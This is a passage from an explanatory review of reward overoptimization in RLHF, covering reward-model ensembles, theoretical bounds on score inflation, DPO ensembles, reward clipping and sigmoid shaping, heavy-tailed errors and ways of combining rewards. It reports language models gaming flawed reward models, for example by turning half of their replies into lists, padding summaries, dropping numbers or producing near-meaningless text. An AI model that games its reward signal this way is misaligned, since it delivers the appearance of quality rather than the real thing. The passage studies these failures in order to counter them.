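Eisenstein and colleagues at Google asked whether the members of an ensemble differ enough that some avoid the mistakes others make. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. For each task, they fine-tuned each language model into five reward models using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, writing helpful replies and writing factually consistent news summaries.

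The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries or replies, they disagreed more than half the time. When the largest models picked from 64 summaries, the gain measured by a model with a different pretraining seed was about a quarter smaller than the gain measured by the model that made the selection. It was only about a tenth smaller when the two models shared a pretraining seed. Models with the same pretraining therefore tend to overrate the same responses.

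This is why ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better. When such an ensemble of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries by mean score, a still larger reward model scored the choice above the original language model's output 90 percent of the time. The figure was 87.3 percent when the members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 85.3 percent for a single reward model.

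Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the language models' outputs. In the preference data for helpful replies, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the model's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. The ensemble did not prevent any of these changes because its members all rewarded them.

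### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-*n* selection, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. Part of the difference comes from how they measured success. Coste and colleagues treated a gold model's scores as the truth, so if that model overrates long answers, longer answers count as better. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and looked for specific patterns in the answers that those data did not support.

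They also varied pretraining, which let them compare ensembles with more similar and less similar members. They trained each language model roughly to convergence at every strength of the KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the scores during runs of a fixed length. A run that stops early may end before the language model has learned to exploit all the errors it could in the reward models.

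Best-of-*n* selection in the Google study used at most 64 responses instead of 12,500, so the KL divergence from the original model was at most about 3.2 instead of 8.4. With fewer responses to search, the mean is less exposed to rare inflated scores, which probably helps explain why Eisenstein and colleagues found so little difference between the rules.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used a gold model, with four-member ensembles of up to 2.7 billion parameters per member. But taking the minimum score across members and penalizing variance both still led to overoptimization during reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues attribute this to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of comparisons between familiar responses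 but only 58.1 percent of those with unfamiliar ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. Unfamiliar responses also became more common as training went on, and an ensemble helps with them only if its members score them differently.

### How far a search can inflate the score

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much an ensemble can overrate the response it selects. Let $z_1,\dots,z_K$ be the errors in the ensemble's mean score for *K* responses to one prompt, and suppose their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance *v*. For any positive number *t*,

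$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k z_k\right]\le\frac1t\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tz_k}\right]\le\frac{\log K}{t}+\frac{tv}{2}.$$

The first step replaces the largest exponential with the sum of all of them, and the second uses the assumption about the tails. Choosing the best *t* gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k z_k\right]\le\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

The selected response's expected score therefore exceeds its true quality by at most this amount, plus any average offset shared by all responses to the prompt. The expected loss of quality compared with the best response in the sample is at most twice as large.

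The bound grows slowly with the number of responses. With *v* = 1, it is 2.6 for 32 responses and 3.7 for 1,024. An ensemble lowers *v*, but correlated errors limit the reduction. Suppose each of five reward models has an error variance of 1 and any two have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the mean's error is then 0.6, so the ensemble's bound for about 320 responses is the same as a single model's bound for 32. With an unlimited number of such models, the variance would fall only to 0.5, and the bound would reach that same value at 1,024 responses.

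The bound depends on the assumption about the tails. In the earlier example with one flawed response in 1,000, the error has a variance of only 0.08. Treating the error as normal gives an overstatement of at most 1.1 when selecting from 1,000 responses, but the actual figure is 5.7. A search exploits rare, large errors, and a variance estimated from ordinary responses is a poor guide to them. If the search adapts to earlier scores, the bound also requires the errors to satisfy the same tail assumption given everything the search has already found. Reinforcement learning may well violate that condition.

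### Shared errors and disagreement

Lowering the variance doesn't help with an error that all members share. As with panels of judges, such an error can't be detected from the scores, because they would be the same if the overrated responses really were that much better. Taking the median, taking the minimum or penalizing variance therefore can't remove it.

An ensemble whose members disagree less can even have the larger error. If each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, Afrin and Shihab's formulas give the following results for two ensembles of five.

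| | Similar members | Diverse members |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared error | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of each member's own error | 0.25 | 4 |
| Expected disagreement (variance among members) | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Variance of the mean's error | 1.05 | 0.8 |

The diverse members disagree 16 times as much as the similar ones, but their mean is more accurate. A variance penalty would heavily reduce the diverse members' scores and barely change those of the similar members. The penalty is most useful when high disagreement indicates an inflated score, as with response B, and least useful when diverse members disagree about everything.

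Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules on a small test. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics word problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for 44 problems. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the variance penalty for 13, and the best single judge for 9. None of the rules was reliably better or worse than the mean. The test could have detected only large differences, because the language model solves only 3 percent of such problems.

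Here the researchers could count the correct answers because they had an answer key. Afrin and Shihab also devised a guarantee on the error that uses such external checks, but it would have needed about 100,000 pairs of answers to be useful, and they had 80.

### Requiring agreement without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's implicit score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. This method also overoptimizes, so Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the minimum to it in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They split the preference data into separate parts and train a small add-on to the language model on each. After aligning the zero points, they give each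 response the lowest probability any member assigns to it, then rescale these probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, and another gives them 40, 1 and 59 percent. Leaving aside the alignment, the minimums are 40, 1 and 10 percent, which rescale to about 78, 2 and 20 percent. The imitation program of Cohen and colleagues also took the minimums, but used the leftover probability, 49 percent in this example, to ask for help. Barla and colleagues suggest something similar for their exact method, which draws responses from one member and rejects many of them when the members disagree. After too many rejections, the system could say that it doesn't know the answer.

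In tests, ordinary direct preference optimization improved for a few rounds of training and then got much worse, while the ensemble levelled off. The ensemble's responses beat the original model's 76.1 percent of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two other methods for countering overoptimization reached 70.7 and 82.8 percent. The ensemble also worked on a 34-billion-parameter model, which is still small by current standards.

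As with the blocks in median-of-means, each extra member leaves less data for the others. Two or three members were enough in these tests, and adding more made the results worse on both 7-billion-parameter models. The theorem behind the method requires far more members, such as 27 for a single prompt with ten possible responses at 95 percent confidence, so only the experiments support using two or three. The theorem also covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses.

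### What caution costs

Tests by Eisenstein and colleagues show what developers lose by choosing a cautious rule when the mean would have been good enough. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the original language model, as scored by the larger reward model. It covers the ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, which selected from 64 summaries or 32 replies.

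| Rule | Summaries, smallest models | Summaries, largest models | Replies, smallest models | Replies, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| Median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 79.2 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |

The cautious rules did best only for summaries with the smallest reward models, whose errors were probably largest. With the largest models, taking the minimum lost about 40 percent of the ensemble's gain in average score over a single model for summaries, and about 60 percent for replies. These results may partly be an artefact, since the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble and may share its errors.

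Caution did not always help under heavy optimization either. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to write replies with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 caused overoptimization. The larger model's average score fell from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean, from 1.70 to 0.64 with the mean minus the standard deviation, and from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model. In these tests, using several models mattered more than the method of combining them. Fu and Xue (2026) found the same in *UMM-RM* for accuracy on pairs of helpful responses. Ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter models scored between 54.6 and 55.0 percent whether they used the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty, while a single model scored 44.6 percent.

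Ensembles also need more memory and computing time. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reduced both by giving one reward model three scoring layers and taking the lowest of the three scores. With 1.3 billion parameters, this did about as well as three separate models. But the three layers share almost all the rest of the model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that members with more in common miss more of each other's errors. Ahmed and colleagues measured success with a gold model from the same family as the reward model, so their test might not have revealed errors common to both.

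*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on a fixed data set can make a model exploit reward errors more when it later learns from new responses.

Dai and colleagues object that ensemble penalties also lower the scores of familiar responses, which the reward model can judge fairly well. They instead penalize a response only when it contains words that are very unlikely in that context, judging by the reward model's training data. In their tests, this method reached higher gold scores than taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance. But it also discourages good responses that are unlike anything in the data, even when every ensemble member would have scored them correctly.

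## Clipping and saturating the reward signal

Ensemble rules limit how much one reward model can affect the combined score. A developer with a single reward model can limit the score itself, so that a badly overrated response scores only slightly higher than a good one.

### Three ways to bound a score

A *fixed ceiling* clips scores from above at a set value. *Running clipping* keeps each score within one standard deviation of the average of recent scores, so its limits move during training. *Sigmoid shaping* subtracts a reference score, usually that of the starting model's own response to the same prompt, and applies the sigmoid function:

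$$\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}} .$$

Reward models use this formula for human preferences, so the shaped reward is the estimated probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference.

The table assumes that recent scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reference score is 1.

| Rule | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
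| No bound | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Fixed ceiling of 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Running clipping | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Raising the raw reward from 3 to 30 adds 13.5 times as much to the reward signal as raising it from 1 to 3 when there is no bound, but only about a third as much under the sigmoid.

### A comparison of shaping methods

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the sigmoid with seven alternatives and with no shaping. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the win rates, adjusted for length. A win rate of 50 percent means no improvement.

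| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Running clipping | 0.0% |
| No shaping | 0.1% |

The three methods missing from the table also scored about zero. One standardized the scores, and the other two changed how the reward model learns. Without shaping, the model answered a request for slides about chips in aerospace with a nearly meaningless string of technical and cosmic words.

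Part of the gap may come from the KL penalty. The sigmoid caps the reward at 1, so a given penalty restrains the model much more than it does when scores can reach 30. These runs used a weak penalty of 0.005. In a separate test without shaping, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. The table therefore doesn't show how well unshaped scores would do with a well-chosen penalty.

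The sigmoid also barely raised the peak win rate during training. Its main advantage was that the win rate stayed high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. During a second pass through the data, win rates fell with min-max scaling and weight averaging but stayed high with the sigmoid.

Weight averaging combines reward models without bounding the score. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, using different settings and data orders, and average their parameters instead of their scores. The resulting network takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. This works because models with the same pretraining remain similar enough to average without losing accuracy. Averaging tends to keep what all the runs learned and weaken the effect of mislabelled examples that each run memorized differently.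 In a summarization test, a language model trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4 percent of the time. But a flaw that every run learned will probably survive the averaging. The method also can't combine models with different pretraining, which made the best ensembles in tests by Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Why a moving limit might fail

In another experiment by Fu and colleagues, a fixed reward ceiling of 5 reduced overoptimization, but clipping at a running limit did not prevent it. They don't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that overrated responses raise the running limit, which then restricts their rewards less.

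Suppose ordinary responses score 1 or 3 equally often, and the language model learns to exploit a flaw in the scoring with responses that score 30. The table shows the limits once the running statistics reflect this new behaviour.

| Share of responses scoring 30 | Clipping limits | Reward for a score of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| 10% | −3.7 to 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 to 30.0 | 30 |

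By the time half the responses exploit the flaw, the clip no longer restrains it. A fixed ceiling would still pay 5.

This can't be the whole explanation, because min-max scaling did well even though its limits also move with the scores. It subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. Perhaps it works because the largest possible reward stays fixed relative to the KL penalty. But a single score of 30 squeezes scores of 1 and 3 into the bottom tenth of the range.

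An upper limit also helped in a test of instruction following. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a bonus for responses with a suitable likelihood under a reference model. Response quality was 3.98 before training. It was 4.01 after training with both a lower and an upper limit on that likelihood, and 3.51 after training without the upper limit.

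### The role of the training algorithm

PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward a response will earn. Fu and colleagues argue that very large scores make this prediction harder and destabilize training. They prove that shaping limits the variance of the total discounted reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They use a γ of 0.999, which makes the limit a million, too loose to explain much. The sigmoid reward arrives only once, at the end of a response, and lies between 0 and 1, so a more informative limit on its variance is 1/4.

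The benefit was smaller under GRPO, an algorithm without a critic. GRPO generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate without shaping fell from about 68 to 52 percent during training, while with sigmoid shaping it ended near 62 percent. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the unshaped reward did slightly better, at 84 percent against 81 with shaping.

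Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the missing critic. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may also contribute, because it already caps each response's normalized score. In a group of five, no response can be more than two standard deviations above the average, whether it scores 30 or 3,000.

### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty is meant to keep a language model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail when errors make the scores heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential. A language model can then reach any average score, however high, while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model.

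The proof constructs such a model. It behaves like the starting model, except that it gives responses scoring above *t* a total probability of *c*/*t*. Those responses add roughly *c* or more to the average score. If their original probability was *q*, the KL divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c}{tq}.$$

With a heavy tail, log(1/*q*) grows more slowly than *t*, so this penalty shrinks to zero as *t* rises. The table shows the penalty for raising the average by about 10.

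| Threshold *t* | Probability needed | KL divergence if *q* = 1/*t*³ | KL divergence if *q* = e^(−*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed case requires changing only one response in 100,000, so average true quality hardly changes unless true quality can also be enormous. With the exponential tail, raising the average reward by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least about 7.6.

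Bounding each response's score removes this loophole. If scores lie between 0 and 5, responses with a total probability of 0.001 percent can add at most 0.00005 to the average. Raising the average by 1 point requires moving at least 20 percent of the probability to other responses, which means a KL divergence of at least 0.08. Bounding only the average score doesn't help, because rare responses with enormous scores can push the average up to its limit with almost no KL divergence.

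Bounding the reward also limits how far the best policy can drift from the starting model. The starting model has no penalty and a reward of at least zero, so a model that maximizes reward minus penalty can't have a KL divergence above *B*/β, where *B* is the highest possible reward and β is the penalty's strength. For the sigmoid with β = 0.005, however, this limit is 200, which allows almost any behaviour.

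Heavy tails are one danger, but others may be more common. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters and found mostly light tails. A direct search for high-scoring text found only extremely improbable strings. Using the best string 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and a gain of about 0.02 points.

They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. If only mediocre responses have errors, the highest scores can still go mostly to those responses, and the gain in quality disappears.

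### Ceilings in best-of-*n* selection

Light-tailed scores can also mislead a search. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses questions on which correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. If both are normally distributed, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about $n^*$ responses, where

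$$\ln n^*=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2 .$$

Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (*c*) and wrong (*w*) answers. If correct answers have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, $n^*$ is about 90. When $n$ is far larger than $n^*$, the selected answer is almost certainly wrong.

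Suppose half the answers are correct and the developer caps the reward at 3, breaking ties at random. Half the correct answers reach the cap, but only 6.7 percent of the wrong ones do, so with many responses to choose from, the selected answer is correct about 88 percent of the time.

Sigmoid shaping would not change which output best-of-*n* selection picks, because selection uses only the order of the scores and the sigmoid preserves that order. Shaping matters when the size of a score affects training, or when a developer adds several scores together.

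### Adding several rewards

Developers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless, and use a separate reward model for each property. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes taking the logarithm of each sigmoid reward and adding the results. The table compares this with two other sums. Each percentage is the estimated probability that a response is better than the reference on that property. X and Y are the paper's example, and Z and W extend it.

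| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Raw scores | Sigmoids | Log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 1.80 | −0.21 |
| Y | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 1.44 | −0.81 |
| Z | 1% | 99.99% | 4.62 | 1.01 | −4.61 |
| W | 45% | 45% | −0.40 | 0.90 | −1.60 |

The raw sum ranks Z first, although Z is almost certainly unhelpful. The sum of sigmoids ranks X first but still ranks Z above W. Only the log-sigmoid sum ranks Z last. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the two judgements are independent, the log-sigmoid sum ranks responses by their probability of being good on both properties. That probability is 81 percent for X and about 45 percent for Y.

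A log-sigmoid never exceeds zero, so a very high score on one property can't compensate for failure on the other. But it has no lower limit, so one reward model can nearly veto a response by itself. If that model mistakenly scores a response 30 points below the reference, the sum falls by about 30.

In tests, the log-sigmoid sum improved both properties at once more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores did. With a single reward, the transformation also led to fewer needless lists and less advice to consult a professional. These results are hard to reconcile with the transformation's 47.6 percent win rate in the comparison by Fu and colleagues. The two studies used different models, data and evaluators, and neither isolates the cause of the discrepancy.

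Combining rewards under GRPO raises another problem, because developers usually add them before normalizing. If two responses are scored on two yes-or-no rewards and the first earns neither, the second gets a normalized value of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which gives 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that separate normalization also prevents the reward with the largest scale from dominating. Variance normalization likewise prevents the moral theory with the largest scale from dominating when moral theories are combined.

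Rewards on the same scale can still have unequal influence. Liu and colleagues found that a model may concentrate on an easy reward, such as keeping answers short, even when a harder one has a larger weight. To prevent this, they count the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold.

Adding correlated rewards can also count the same information twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) removes the correlations before adding the rewards, but this can turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted 1 and 0.3, the smaller weight becomes negative once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics test with a correlation of about 0.98, the weights became 2.94 and −2.01, and the reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. On a different task with three rewards, the method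 raised the average training reward by 3.8 percent but did not improve accuracy on new problems.

### What a bound hides

Clipping gives good and excellent answers the same reward once they pass a fixed ceiling. A sigmoid still ranks them, but the difference becomes negligible, as with bounded utility. For example, the rewards for responses 10 and 20 points above the reference differ by less than 0.00005. Losing these differences matters most when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its rewards were clipped.

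*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a fixed ceiling on the reward when a reward model steers a language model's word choices. With one steering method, the ceiling lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96, barely above the unsteered model's 2.95. With another, it raised the score slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. A sigmoid centred on a separate threshold for each prompt scored 3.37 and 3.40, respectively.

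They also prove that, given a KL penalty and a maximum reward, the best bounded reward gives the maximum to every response above a threshold and zero to those below. The threshold equals the resulting model's average quality. Rewarding good and excellent answers equally can therefore be the right choice if the threshold is right. But the theorem assumes that the original scores measure quality correctly, and the tests used the same reward model for steering and for measuring the average score.

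Errors in the highest scores do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) shows in a theoretical model that reversing the ranking of the best responses makes performance collapse under strong optimization. Ranking only the best 10 percent correctly is enough for near-optimal performance at moderate KL divergence.

Their practical method uses a bounded score, the weighted share of listed criteria that a response meets. Excellent and very good answers can easily tie, so they had a language model compare top responses and add criteria that separate them. The maximum score stayed the same, but more of the scale now distinguished between the best answers. This change raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7 to 34.4 percent on medical questions and from 37.2 to 49.6 percent on financial ones.
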